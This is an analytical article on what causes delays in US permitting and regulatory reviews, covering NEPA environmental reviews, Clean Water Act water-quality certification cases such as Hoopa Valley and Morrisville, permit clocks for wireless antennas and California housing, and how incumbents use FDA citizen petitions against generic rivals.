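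Justice Kavanaugh blamed earlier court decisions for making "litigation-averse agencies" take longer and write more, SCOTUSblog reports. He also wrote that fewer projects are now completed or even started. His opinion supports the litigation explanation, but it is a judge's account and doesn't measure the problem. Officials will probably shorten their studies only once they trust lower courts to follow the ruling.

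### Staff, money and other laws

Many researchers think NEPA is blamed for delays that have other causes. In 2022, Ruple, Pleune and colleagues studied about 41,000 Forest Service reviews and traced many delays to small budgets, staff turnover, slow information from applicants and the demands of other laws. They also found that a simpler level of review often did not lead to a faster decision, which is what one would expect if files were waiting for staff.

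Each of these causes can lengthen a review without anyone adding an unnecessary study. When the only wildlife specialist in an office leaves, the review stalls until a replacement arrives and learns the case. If a developer moves an access road halfway through, the agency has to repeat part of its analysis. A project may also need permits under the Endangered Species Act or the Clean Water Act, and sometimes a state water certification with its own deadline. Agencies often do this work during the NEPA review, so it adds to the recorded time, but it would still be required if NEPA were repealed.

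Delays after the analysis is finished also support this explanation. The rules required agencies to wait only 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but in the 2010–2024 data the median gap was 2.8 months and the mean was 5.3. The Council on Environmental Quality concludes that something other than its own rules delayed these decisions. In its earlier data, there were 118 final statements for which agencies had not issued a decision by June 2019 or did not plan to issue one.

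The law professor David Adelman also found, in 2024, that fewer than 5 percent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 had needed an impact statement. Full NEPA review therefore cannot explain delays at most completed projects. But some developers may have chosen private land to avoid a federal review, and others may have given up, so figures for completed projects may understate NEPA's influence.

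The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that generally favors stronger regulation, says environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data to show that NEPA plays a significant role in delays. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust confident complaints about NEPA, but it doesn't show that the law causes no delay.

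In 2018 Adelman and Robert Glicksman also challenged the idea that environmental groups sue mainly to slow projects down. They found that these groups won more often than other plaintiffs. If the groups were suing only for delay, they should have brought weaker cases and lost more often. This is reasonable evidence that many of the lawsuits had merit, but weaker evidence about motive, since a group can have a sound legal complaint and still sue mainly for the delay.

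Comparisons between agencies are harder to interpret. According to the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favors free markets, agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. Hurried studies may contain more mistakes, or long, defensive studies may deter lawsuits. But the agencies also handle different projects. Many lawsuits against the Forest Service concern logging in the Pacific Northwest, which might attract opposition however long the review took.

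Fear of litigation and understaffing can both slow the same project's review. Ruple, Pleune and colleagues also found an aversion to litigation throughout the Forest Service. An agency that studies extra topics to protect itself needs more specialists, and the work takes longer if it is short of them. Hiring would shorten the queue, but the agency would still have a reason to add topics. It could drop some topics if courts became more lenient, but would still have to fill its vacancies.

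### The 2023 limits

In June 2023, Congress limited the time and length of environmental reviews in the Fiscal Responsibility Act. Agencies now have two years to complete an impact statement and one year to complete an environmental assessment. Excluding appendices, a statement can be up to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and an assessment can be up to 75.

An agency that needs more time can extend its deadline by a specified period. If it misses the deadline, the project is not automatically approved and the review continues, but the agency must report the delay to Congress, and the project's sponsor can go to court over it.

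The review clock starts when the agency decides that it needs an impact statement, tells the applicant that a right-of-way application is complete, or publishes its notice of intent, whichever comes first. The agency largely controls all three, much as the FDA decides whether a device application is complete enough to start its clock.

When the Council on Environmental Quality published its 2020 report, agencies were already doing a lot of work before the notice. Some consulted other agencies, collected environmental data and decided what to study. If an agency moves a year of this work ahead of the notice, a review that used to take 35 months will count as 23 months in the official figures and meet the deadline, but the developer will wait just as long.

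The official data give no date for a developer's first contact with an agency, so they cannot show whether this has become more common. The incentive predates the 2023 law, since a 2017 executive order set a two-year goal for major infrastructure projects. Some of the improvement since 2019 could therefore come from later notices. Early work can also save time, for instance if a developer learns before paying for a detailed design that a route crosses a protected wetland.

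Under the new limits, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed its environmental review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in about 17 months by its own count. It published its notice in June 2024 and its final statement in October 2025, ahead of its 24-month schedule. The commission's statements from 2010 to 2018 averaged about 31 months over the same stages. But this is one prominent project, and the 17 months exclude the work the company and the commission did before the notice.

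Agencies can also save time on later reviews by studying a whole region or program once and relying on that study for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that these "tiered" impact statements took a median of 593 days for low-carbon energy projects, compared with 1,087 for standard ones. The broader study took a median of 914 days. On these figures, the time saved on two projects would exceed the time spent on the broader study, though the samples were small.

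The page limits have had a modest effect so far. Zapatka and Landau counted 500 words as a page and left out appendices, so their figures are lower than the official page counts. The median length of impact statements for energy projects fell from 260 pages before the law to 212 afterwards. Of the statements completed since then, 32 percent were within the 150-page limit, another 33 percent were within the higher limit of 300 pages, and 35 percent were longer than that. The length of assessments hardly changed, probably because most were already short enough.

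Zapatka and Landau did not measure the appendices, so agencies may have moved some of the missing pages there. An agency worried about lawsuits has good reason to move material instead of deleting it, since a judge can still see that the agency studied the topic. A shorter main text may still help readers, but moving the material would save the agency little work.

It is too early to tell how the deadlines have affected review times. Half of the fall in the median since 2019 had happened by 2022, before the law passed, and many statements finished in 2024 had also begun before then. An early average for reviews begun under the new law would be misleadingly low, as with the FDA's recent device submissions.

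The first official count of missed deadlines, the Council on Environmental Quality's *2025 Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025), has a similar problem. The Council asked agencies about deadlines missed between June 3, 2023, and June 3, 2025, but an impact statement begun on the day the law took effect would have come due only at the end of that period. A better test would follow all the reviews that began in a given year, including unfinished and abandoned ones, and measure time from the developer's first application.

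### Rules and legislation in late 2026

Since the deadlines took effect, the Council on Environmental Quality has removed all its regulations on how agencies should carry out NEPA. The final rule confirming the removal, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, took effect on January 8, 2026. The act still applies, including the 2023 limits, but agencies no longer share one set of binding rules from the Council. The removed rules defined a page as 500 words, excluding maps and tables.

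Congress has also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much broader permitting bill. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that it limits the length of lawsuits and the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act. It also makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits already issued. The Senate approved it 62–33 in November 2026. The House followed on December 1 and sent the bill to President Trump, who supports it (EconoTimes, 2026, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*).

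Renewable energy developers, oil and gas companies and many unions lobbied for the bill. Many environmental groups said it would weaken important safeguards, and several tribal groups opposed it over consultation on historic sites. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, warned that it would cut the deadline for suing over a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).

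A shorter period for filing lawsuits would help investors, who would know sooner whether a project faced a challenge. It might do little to shorten the studies, because a well-organized opponent can still sue within 150 days and the agency would still want to leave no gaps. Narrowing what agencies have to study should do more to reduce the extra work they do to guard against lawsuits, but it would also increase the risk that an agency overlooks a real harm.

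### Projects never proposed and harms avoided

Even complete records of review times would leave out projects that developers never proposed. The number of impact statements fell from 1,776 in 1976 to 577 in 1984, and fewer than 200 led to a decision in each year from 2010 to 2018. Bennon and Wilson think sponsors pursued fewer large projects that needed federal approval. But agencies also used simpler reviews more often and designed some projects to stay below the threshold for a full statement. Making a project smaller for this reason might make it less useful, less harmful, or both.

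A project can also change greatly without failing. In 1972 a court halted the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, after the state had cleared a third of the route. California settled the case in 1979 by agreeing to a long list of conditions, including new housing expected to cost $300 million. The freeway opened in 1993 at a cost of about $2.2 billion, compared with an original budget of $500 million. No one could tell from the length of the environmental review how much of the extra money bought something worthwhile.

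The benefits of review are just as hard to measure from the dates. Suppose an agency spends six extra months studying a power line and then moves it away from a wetland. The official data would show the extra six months but not that the wetland was spared. Bennon and Wilson think NEPA has probably helped the environment overall, because officials who must study harm and consider alternatives are likely to avoid some of that harm. They also argue that the power to delay projects must have imposed widespread costs, and that nobody can fully measure either effect.

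## Court cases on restarted and stopped clocks

Some projects that go through federal environmental review also need a state certificate under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act. This requirement applies when a project needs a federal license or permit and may discharge into protected waters, as a dam or a pipeline can. The state certifies that the discharge will meet water quality requirements, and it can attach conditions that become part of the federal license. If the state refuses, the federal agency cannot license the project.

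The state has a "reasonable period" to act, up to one year after it receives the request. If it doesn't act in time, it loses its right to decide, and the federal agency can proceed.

Most of the important cases concern hydropower dams, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses for 30 to 50 years. Judge Edwards explained in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that a year is often too short for states' reviews of these dams. States ask for new studies of fish or water flow, and nobody may have collected such data at an old dam since it was last licensed decades earlier.

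Suppose a state needs a fish study that will take 18 months from the day it receives the request. The state can certify the project in month 12 without the study, perhaps with strict conditions in case the fish turn out to be at risk. It can refuse "without prejudice", which lets the applicant file again. Or the applicant can withdraw the request in month 11 and resubmit it the same day, which gives the state until month 23, five months after the study ends.

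If the applicant refiles immediately after a refusal in month 12, the new deadline is month 24, almost the same as if it had withdrawn and resubmitted. But a refusal is on the record and the applicant can contest it, while a withdrawal looks like the applicant's own choice, even if a state official suggested it.

### The Klamath dams

For decades, applicants withdrew and resubmitted requests in this way, and FERC accepted the practice despite some misgivings. It reached the D.C. appeals court because of a plan to remove four dams on the Klamath River, which flows from Oregon into California.

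*Jumping Through Hoopa* (McElfish, Glick and White, 2020), a panel discussion among environmental and energy lawyers, describes how the plan came about. The power company PacifiCorp had applied for a new license, found that it would have to pay for expensive fish passage, and decided to give up four of the dams instead. After years of negotiation with both states, federal agencies, several tribes, conservation groups and irrigators, it signed a settlement to remove them. The first version needed approval from Congress and never got it. Under the amended version, PacifiCorp would transfer the dams to a new nonprofit corporation, which would demolish them.

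The plan needed public funding, new state laws and further permits. To allow time, the settlement required PacifiCorp to withdraw and resubmit its certification requests every year. The company did so with a one-page letter and did not change the request. The states went more than a decade without deciding on certification.

The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had joined the talks but, frustrated by the slow progress, refused to sign. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the two states had lost their authority. FERC refused in 2014, and the Tribe went to court.

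In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the court ruled for the Tribe, holding that a state waives its authority when it agrees with an applicant to keep withdrawing and resubmitting the same request for more than a year. Otherwise, a state could control whether and when FERC issued a federal license by never deciding on the request. Oregon and California, which had declined to take part in the case, lost their authority.

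The arrangement was clearly a way around the deadline, but the people involved were organizing the removal of four dams, which came down in 2023 and 2024. The ruling also shows a weakness of waiver as a penalty. The states lost their power to set conditions protecting the river because they had delayed, even though the Tribe downstream had reason to want a healthy river. The loss of state authority also did not require FERC to decide quickly.

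### Who asked for the withdrawal?

The *Hoopa Valley* ruling covered a written agreement. FERC soon went further and found waivers where it saw an unwritten, "functional" agreement, according to Kirk's 2024 law journal article *FERC v. States*. The main question in most later disputes was who had wanted the extra time.

| Dispute | What the state did | Did it lose its authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Placer County, California (FERC, 2019) | Explicitly asked for withdrawals over five years | Yes |
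| New York pipeline (appeals court, 2021) | Asked the company to agree to a later receipt date | Yes |
| McMahan hydropower project, North Carolina (appeals court, 2021) | Suggested resubmitting after the applicant had raised the idea | No |
| Four California hydropower projects (appeals court, 2022) | Sent emails and comments recommending or expecting resubmission | No |
| Turlock, California (appeals court, 2022) | Refused without prejudice | No |

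In the North Carolina case, the state had sent the applicant a letter suggesting that it withdraw and resubmit its application, with a date for refiling and details of the fee. FERC treated this as coordination. The judges disagreed, partly because FERC had ignored a state employee's sworn statement that the state agency never required the withdrawal. They sent the case back and told FERC to put the state's conditions into the license.

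The California emails came closer to a request. State officials had advised one applicant to resubmit as soon as possible because its environmental documents were incomplete, and had then recommended doing so by a specific date. The appeals court still found too little evidence of a scheme, saying that routine informational emails were not enough to take away a state's power to protect its water.

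These decisions leave little difference between advising an applicant to withdraw and asking it to. An official who understands the difference can word the message as advice. In *Turlock*, the state did not need the applicant's cooperation, because the court accepted that refusing a request without prejudice counts as acting on it.

Judges have also disagreed about how much a state must do within the year. FERC holds that the state must grant, refuse or expressly waive the certificate. But the law says only that a state loses its authority if it "fails or refuses to act", and the judges in the North Carolina case suggested, without deciding, that "acting" might mean something short of a final decision. If other courts adopted that reading, a state could take longer than a year as long as it kept working on the request.

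A waiver can also come too late to help the applicant. New York had refused to certify the Constitution gas pipeline, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2017. After *Hoopa Valley*, FERC decided that the state had already lost its authority, so the refusal no longer counted. The developer still dropped the project in early 2020, for other reasons, according to McElfish and colleagues.

### An applicant that wanted the delay

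The village of Morrisville, Vermont, had run a small hydropower project under a federal license since 1981. It asked the state for a certificate in January 2014. Vermont had already said it wanted more water left in the rivers for wildlife and tighter control of reservoir levels, both much stricter than what the village had planned.

The two sides negotiated for months and exchanged new studies. In November 2014 the village withdrew and resubmitted its request, saying this would give the state time to consider a revised proposal. It did so again in September 2015 because its trustees wanted new cost estimates. Vermont agreed to the second extension only if the village accepted its recommendations on water flow and gave a firm timetable for finishing its work. Less than a year later, the state issued a certificate with conditions.

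None of the three requests was open for a full year, although the first two together took 20 months. An official count of time per request would have shown Vermont meeting its deadline each time.

The village disliked the conditions, especially a minimum water level for one reservoir that led FERC to ask for further engineering studies. It challenged the conditions in Vermont's courts and lost in 2019. It then argued that Vermont had waived its authority years earlier by allowing the withdrawals. FERC rejected this argument, as did the D.C. appeals court in May 2025.

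Edwards wrote that the village had withdrawn its requests because it wanted more time to negotiate. Internal correspondence gave the village some support, since it mentioned a suggestion from state officials that the village withdraw and resubmit. The judges replied that even if the first withdrawal followed the state's advice, nothing showed that Vermont wanted the delay. The state had published its concerns before the village applied and could have imposed its conditions on time.

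If the village had won, any applicant could have asked for more time, negotiated, and then claimed a waiver if it disliked the result. States would have had good reason to refuse every request for more time and reject applications when the year was nearly up. The ruling makes it safer for states to agree to wait and keep negotiating.

The opinion also explains why an applicant may prefer a slow review. When a dam's license expires, FERC issues annual licenses that let the owner keep operating on the old terms until the review ends. If the new terms would require the owner to release more water past the turbines, each year of delay lets it generate electricity under the old terms for another year. The developer of a new pipeline, by contrast, can't earn anything until it has its permits, so the one-year limit protects it from delay by the state. At an old dam, the public may need that protection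 because delay can suit both the owner and the state.

*Hoopa Valley* concerned an unchanged request, and the court has not yet said how different a new request must be to restart the clock properly. A redesigned dam gives the applicant a good case for a new year of review, while changing a few pages gives a weaker one.

### A ban on asking

To try to settle part of the dispute, the Environmental Protection Agency announced a rule on December 2, 2026, that forbids states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests (EPA, 2026). The rule takes effect on February 2, 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026). Until then, a 2023 rule without that ban remains in force.

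The new rule also changes when the clock starts. New York once argued that its one-year clock started only when it judged a request complete. An appeals court rejected that in 2018 because it would let a state delay the start indefinitely by asking for more information. The new rule sets a single federal list of what a request must contain, whereas the 2023 rule lets states publish their own.

Under EPA's (2026) January proposal, the clock would not start if any required item was missing, including a copy of the federal application, existing water quality information, and a description and map of the discharges. A state could still ask for more later, but the clock would keep running while it waited. If the applicant didn't supply what the state needed, the state could refuse and give that as the reason.

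A state gets at most one year for each request. Under the 2023 rule, the state and the federal agency agree on the period, and if they cannot agree, the state gets six months. FERC's *Establishing Reasonable Period of Time* (2024) removes the need to negotiate by giving states the full year in every FERC proceeding that requires a certificate.

Industry groups welcomed the proposed changes. GPA Midstream (2026), which represents companies that gather and process natural gas, said in joint comments with other associations that a national list would stop states from prolonging reviews by redefining what counts as complete. The California State Water Resources Control Board (2026) objected that the proposal would weaken the state's role in protecting its water. It planned to rely on state law instead, but warned that this would not always be possible and would add costs for the state and applicants.

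The ban may do less to shorten reviews than either side expects. EPA's proposal still allowed applicants to withdraw on their own initiative and states to refuse without prejudice. A state that lacks a fish study in month 11 can therefore say that it is about to refuse, and the applicant can choose to withdraw. EPA considered judging states by their intentions but thought this would be hard to do. Its simpler rule is easier to enforce, but it regulates only what officials ask for and doesn't make them work faster. If states obey the rule but work no faster, refusals without prejudice should become more common while total review time stays about the same.

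### Wireless antennas and California housing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how long cities may take to decide on permits for wireless equipment. Under its 2018 order, a city has 60 days to decide on a small antenna attached to an existing structure and 90 days for one that needs a new structure. If the city says within 10 days what is missing from the application, the clock goes back to zero when the company supplies it. For larger sites, the city has 30 days to send that notice, which pauses the clock instead of resetting it. When the company responds, the city has 10 days to say that something is still missing, and it can't add new demands.

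Resetting the clock does little harm here because it can happen only at the start. If the city sends its notice on day 10, a reset delays the company only 10 days more than a pause would. But when an applicant for a water certificate withdraws in month 11, the reset adds 11 months.

If a city misses the deadline for deciding on a small antenna application, the company can sue, and the court will presume that the city has broken the law, but the company doesn't get its permit automatically. For minor changes to existing towers, however, if the city has not decided within 60 days, the application counts as granted once the company notifies the city in writing.

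Some cities required meetings or other steps before they would accept an application, which delayed the start of the clock. In response, the FCC ruled in 2020 that the clock for changes to existing towers starts once the company has taken the first step the city requires and sent written evidence that its project qualifies.

California's Permit Streamlining Act has a similar weak point. The act limits what a city can demand before accepting an application as complete, but the deadline for the final decision usually runs from the end of the environmental review. For example, a city that finds a project exempt from that review has 60 days from the finding to decide. A city that never finishes the environmental review may therefore never start the clock that leads to automatic approval. In 2025, Assembly Bill 130 addressed this for much new housing in built-up areas by exempting it from environmental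 review and giving cities 30 days to decide after they finish consulting tribes.

| System | When the clock starts | What a request for missing information does | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water certificates, from February 2027 | When the state receives everything on the federal list | The clock keeps running | The state loses its say |
| Small wireless antennas, 2018 order | When the company applies | An early notice resets the clock | The company can sue |
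| Minor changes to existing towers | When the company takes the first required step and sends evidence that the project qualifies | A notice within 30 days pauses the clock | The application counts as granted |
| California development projects | Completeness check: when the applicant files. Final decision: usually after environmental review | The city cannot add new items when the applicant resubmits | The project counts as approved, if the public has had notice |

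The California Supreme Court decided an earlier dispute like Morrisville's in *Bickel v. City of Piedmont* (1997). Homeowners had agreed to postpone hearings while they revised their building plans. When the city turned them down, they argued that the deadline had passed, so they already had their permit. The court held that they had given up the benefit of the deadline by agreeing to wait.

The legislature then limited such agreements to a single extension of up to 90 days. This protects applicants from a city that keeps pressing for more time, but it also restricts applicants who need more time themselves. If revising the plans takes 120 days, the city may have to refuse a project that both sides were willing to keep discussing.

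Orders and court opinions like these show particular tactics, but not how often cities use them or whether the rules sped up permits. A company that gets its permit on day 59 has no reason to sue, whether the city hurried to meet the deadline or would have decided by then anyway.

### What ordinary certificates look like

Water certificates have the same problem, and no national dataset exists to correct it. EPA's *Economic Analysis* (2023) of its rule from that year says the agency could not count how many requests states grant, refuse or waive each year. The evidence on how states and applicants responded to *Hoopa Valley* therefore comes mainly from litigation, which is not enough to tell whether reviews became shorter.

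The partial figures EPA collected suggest most requests are routine. Fourteen states reported how long they take, and most decide within 60 to 90 days. North Carolina issued over 90 percent of its certificates in under 60 days between July 2015 and June 2017. Only 32 applications took more than six months, and the state waited on the applicant for an average of more than four months of that time. Once it had complete information, it decided these cases within 21 days on average.

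Refusals are rare too. New York handles about 4,000 requests a year and, before 2020, refused about eight of them, or 0.2 percent. Wisconsin had not refused a certificate for a FERC-regulated dam in over 30 years. It had certified 41 of these dams and waived review of 43. States sometimes waive because they lack the staff to review a request, so a waiver does not always mean a state missed its deadline.

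The states have an interest in these numbers, many of which come from letters state officials sent to EPA while it was deciding how much power states should have. Low refusal rates can also hide withdrawn applications, and a new dock counts the same as an interstate pipeline. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said in announcing the new rule that some states had "weaponized" certification to block projects for reasons unrelated to water quality. Eight refusals in 4,000 would be consistent with his claim if several were for pipelines, but the total does not show which projects were refused.

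Hydropower licensing accounts for a small share of certificates but most of the case law. California's water boards issue more than 1,000 certificates a year. From 2018 to 2021, the state's water rights division issued 29, including amendments to earlier ones, for FERC licenses and other federal approvals to divert or use water. A dam owner can afford years of litigation over a condition that will apply for the next 30 to 50 years, while someone replacing a culvert will usually accept the condition or change the plan.

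Court records also leave out delays that suit everyone involved. PacifiCorp and the two states had agreed to wait, so none of them had reason to complain about the missed deadline. The agreement reached court because a tribe that had refused to sign it spent years challenging it. A similar agreement could last just as long without producing a case if no outsider objected.

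## Evidence on who gains from delay

Almost any delay benefits someone. The owner of an old dam can keep generating power on its old terms while a state reviews the new ones. A drug company keeps its customers while a cheaper rival waits for approval. Gaining from a delay does not by itself show that the beneficiary arranged it, or that the agency has been captured, meaning that a private interest has bent regulation away from the public interest.

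### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They trace the habit to the economist George Stigler, who proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains and loses by it. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation shifts money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

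Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for capture than showing that an industry had a motive or benefited. Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the account is wrong. They must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, that the industry tried to cause this shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

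In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

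Defining the public interest is the hardest part. Engstrom (2013) notes that a claim of capture depends on a difficult counterfactual. For delay, the counterfactual is how long a disinterested reviewer would have taken, which no record shows. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the laws Congress has passed as one possible measure of the public interest. This measure is convenient for review clocks because the law often states a deadline, but it cannot detect when an industry has persuaded Congress to write the law it wanted.

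Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation.

### Petitions against generic drugs

The best-documented attempts to delay a rival come from the drug industry. The first generic copy of a brand-name drug usually costs 5 to 25 percent less than the brand, and once six or more generics are on sale, their price falls to about a quarter of the brand's. The brand typically loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year.

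A brand company can try to postpone this with a citizen petition, which anyone may send to the FDA to ask it to take an action or refrain from one. A petition that asks for action on a pending generic application is called a 505(q) petition, after a section of the law.

Carrier and Minniti, in *Citizen Petitions* (2016), tracked all 124 of these petitions from 2011 through 2015. Brand companies filed 92 percent of them. The FDA had reached 109 substantive decisions, of which 100 were denials by the researchers' count. The petitions' average length rose from 14 pages to 32 over the five years. Of the petitions that were longer than average, the FDA granted one and denied 30.

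The 92 percent denial rate depends partly on how Carrier and Minniti classified mixed decisions. In 23 cases the FDA granted some requests and denied others, and they counted 17 of these as essentially denials. In response to a petition about the eye drug Restasis, for example, the FDA refused to require extra tests of generics but agreed to disclose its testing methods. If all 23 mixed decisions counted as successes for the petitioner, the denial rate would fall to 76 percent, which is still high.

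Some petitions concern real problems. In 2011, two companies asked the FDA to limit certain impurities in the painkiller oxycodone because the impurities might damage DNA. The agency agreed that applicants must meet the limits or submit studies showing that the impurities were not expected to cause cancer or mutations.

Carrier and Minniti also found that 39 percent of the brand products involved had a petition filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or a period of FDA exclusivity. The FDA denied 49 of those 50 petitions. The timing is weaker evidence of intent to delay than the denials are. A 505(q) petition concerns a pending generic application, and such applications are most likely to be near approval when the brand's protection is running out. A company sincerely worried about a generic would often file at the same time as one that only wanted to delay it.

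Teva filed eight petitions between 2008 and 2015 over generic versions of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug, and the FDA denied all eight. In July 2012 Purdue petitioned against a generic version of OxyContin. It filed another petition on the same subject in August and withdrew the first in October. The law gave the FDA 150 days to answer a petition, but the agency spent 191 days on the matter, counting from Purdue's first filing. By refiling, Purdue had in effect reset the clock, although it was neither the reviewer nor the applicant.

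The fullest account of a company's intent comes from a lawsuit over Vancocin, an antibiotic for a life-threatening gut infection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused ViroPharma of submitting 43 petitions between 2006 and 2012 and suing the FDA three times. According to FDAnews' *Judge Partially Dismisses FTC Complaint Alleging Shire Used Fraudulent Petitions*, the FTC said a generic would otherwise have been approved in 2010 or earlier, instead of in April 2012. The FTC's complaint alleges that ViroPharma knew it needed clinical data to persuade the agency but filed without any. It also alleges that the company continued after 16 independent experts unanimously rejected its claims, and that this cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars.

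If the allegations are true, the case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. But no court tried the facts. The FTC sued nearly five years after the FDA had rejected the filings, when the company no longer owned the drug (Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019)). The courts dismissed the case because the law the FTC relied on covers only violations that are happening or about to happen.

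Even on the FTC's account, the FDA's reviewers rejected ViroPharma's arguments. The company relied instead on the agency's duty to answer them. That could still count as capture if it happened regularly, because a company can change how regulation works in practice without persuading any official.

### How often the petitions work

In 2007, Congress tried to remove the benefit of such petitions. The FDA may not delay a generic's approval because of a petition unless it finds the delay necessary to protect public health. It must also answer the petition within 150 days, a limit Congress shortened from 180 in 2012.

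By the FDA's own count, petitions have rarely delayed approvals since then. Carrier and Minniti found that the agency's annual reports attributed delays to six petitions, which held up eight products for 9 to 138 days. In fiscal year 2015, petitions delayed two applications, while the FDA approved 538 of the relevant types, according to Brennan's *FDA Reiterates Concerns on Citizen Petitions Delaying Drug Approvals* (2016).

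Companies could have good reason to keep filing petitions even though almost all of them failed. Suppose a brand drug brings in $3 billion a year, roughly what Copaxone did, and generics would take half of its sales. Each day without generics is worth about $4 million in sales. If a petition costs $1 million (an invented figure), a 1 percent chance of a month's delay is enough to cover the cost. By the FDA's count, about 4 percent of petitions caused a delay.

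The FDA's count may also be too low, since it includes only approvals that the agency says it delayed because of a petition. Between 2011 and 2015, the FDA approved six generics on the day it denied a petition against them and another 17 within a month, ten of them for a single drug. Carrier and Minniti suspect that the agency sometimes waits, because an early denial would let the brand challenge it in court before any generic was on sale. But the dates would look the same if the generics were not ready for approval until then and the FDA timed its denials to match. In 2016, a federal appeals court declined to treat simultaneous decisions as a sign that a petition was a sham.

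The number of petitions has since fallen sharply. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives the outcomes by year, which are grouped here:

| Fiscal years | 505(q) petitions resolved per year | Denied | Granted | Mixed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 19 | 62 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| 2013–2018 | 22 | 98 | 3 | 28 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 7 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

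In September 2019 the FDA finalized guidance saying it would look harder at petitioners' motives and refer petitions meant mainly to cause delay to the FTC. The agency thinks this may have contributed to the drop in petitions. The guidance also set out which petitions fall under section 505(q), so part of the drop may come from reclassification. Companies might be sending similar requests under another heading.

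The FDA has used its new approach at least once. In November 2021 the drug company Par filed a petition over generic versions of vasopressin, a blood-pressure drug. According to the FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the agency replied in 37 days that the petition appeared to be meant for delay and raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue, then referred it to the FTC. The agency reported no delayed approvals in fiscal years 2022 or 2023, when it approved 1,643 applications of the types these petitions can target.

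The records support the claim that incumbents try to delay rivals and have sometimes gained from it, but they provide little evidence that petitions still routinely delay generics. A stronger test would compare approval times for generics that drew petitions with times for similar generics that did not. This would pick up delays that the FDA doesn't count.

The FDA cannot extend the 150-day limit for any reason, even if the petitioner consents. The agency says it must therefore put 505(q) petitions ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns. Congress set the deadline to stop brand companies from slowing their rivals, but it can also put a brand company's petition against a generic ahead of a doctor's petition about a dangerous drug.

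### Why established firms may pass faster

Incumbents could also gain if reviewers treated them better than newcomers. The economist Mary Olson found in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997) that review times for new drugs depended on the company applying as well as on the drug.

Favoritism may explain why established companies have an advantage, but Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* offers another explanation. In its model, the regulator responds to consumers rather than producers and learns about products over time, yet established producers can still have an advantage. Carpenter and Moss say the model demonstrates that Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from who benefits is invalid.

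A reviewer who applies the same standard to every company can still make newcomers wait longer. In a simplified example, the reviewer approves a drug once it is at least 95 percent likely to be good, which means odds of 19 to 1, and each month of clean evidence doubles the odds. Judging by its record, an established company's new drug has an 80 percent chance of being good, or odds of 4 to 1. A newcomer without a record starts at even odds. The established company passes the threshold after three months, at 32 to 1. The newcomer needs five months to reach the same odds, which is two-thirds longer.

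Experience can also help because a company that has applied before knows what the FDA expects and leaves fewer gaps in its application. That advantage doesn't require favoritism either, but it can hurt a small rival that is running out of money just as much as favoritism would.

Safety records could help separate these explanations. In the example, both drugs are 97 percent likely to be good when the reviewer approves them, so they should cause problems equally often. If reviewers were lenient towards established companies, those companies' drugs should cause more problems than newcomers' drugs of similar risk. A difference in waiting times alone doesn't show capture.

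### Devices with no predecessor

Being first can also be a disadvantage. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than later ones. This implies reviews of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

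Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell considerably once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. This suggests that much of the first applicant's extra wait comes from reviewers deciding what evidence to require, rather than from the difficulty of assessing new technology. Later applicants can design their studies to meet those requirements.

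Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers. This is consistent with delay being harder on companies with less money, though small companies may also avoid new device markets for other reasons. A large competitor that waits and copies can therefore benefit from the pioneer's delay without causing it, which falls short of capture. The public still loses if this discourages useful devices, and earlier guidance from the agency could reduce that loss.

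The FDA's longer De Novo reviews of AI devices may partly reflect the same disadvantage, but they also follow a different process.

### Fees and later jobs

Applicants might also influence reviewers through the fees they pay. Companies have a say in the FDA's review goals. The FDA's report on its generic drug program describes that program's goals as agreed between the agency and industry. For new drugs, the FDA says it also consulted patient and consumer advocates, health professionals and others.

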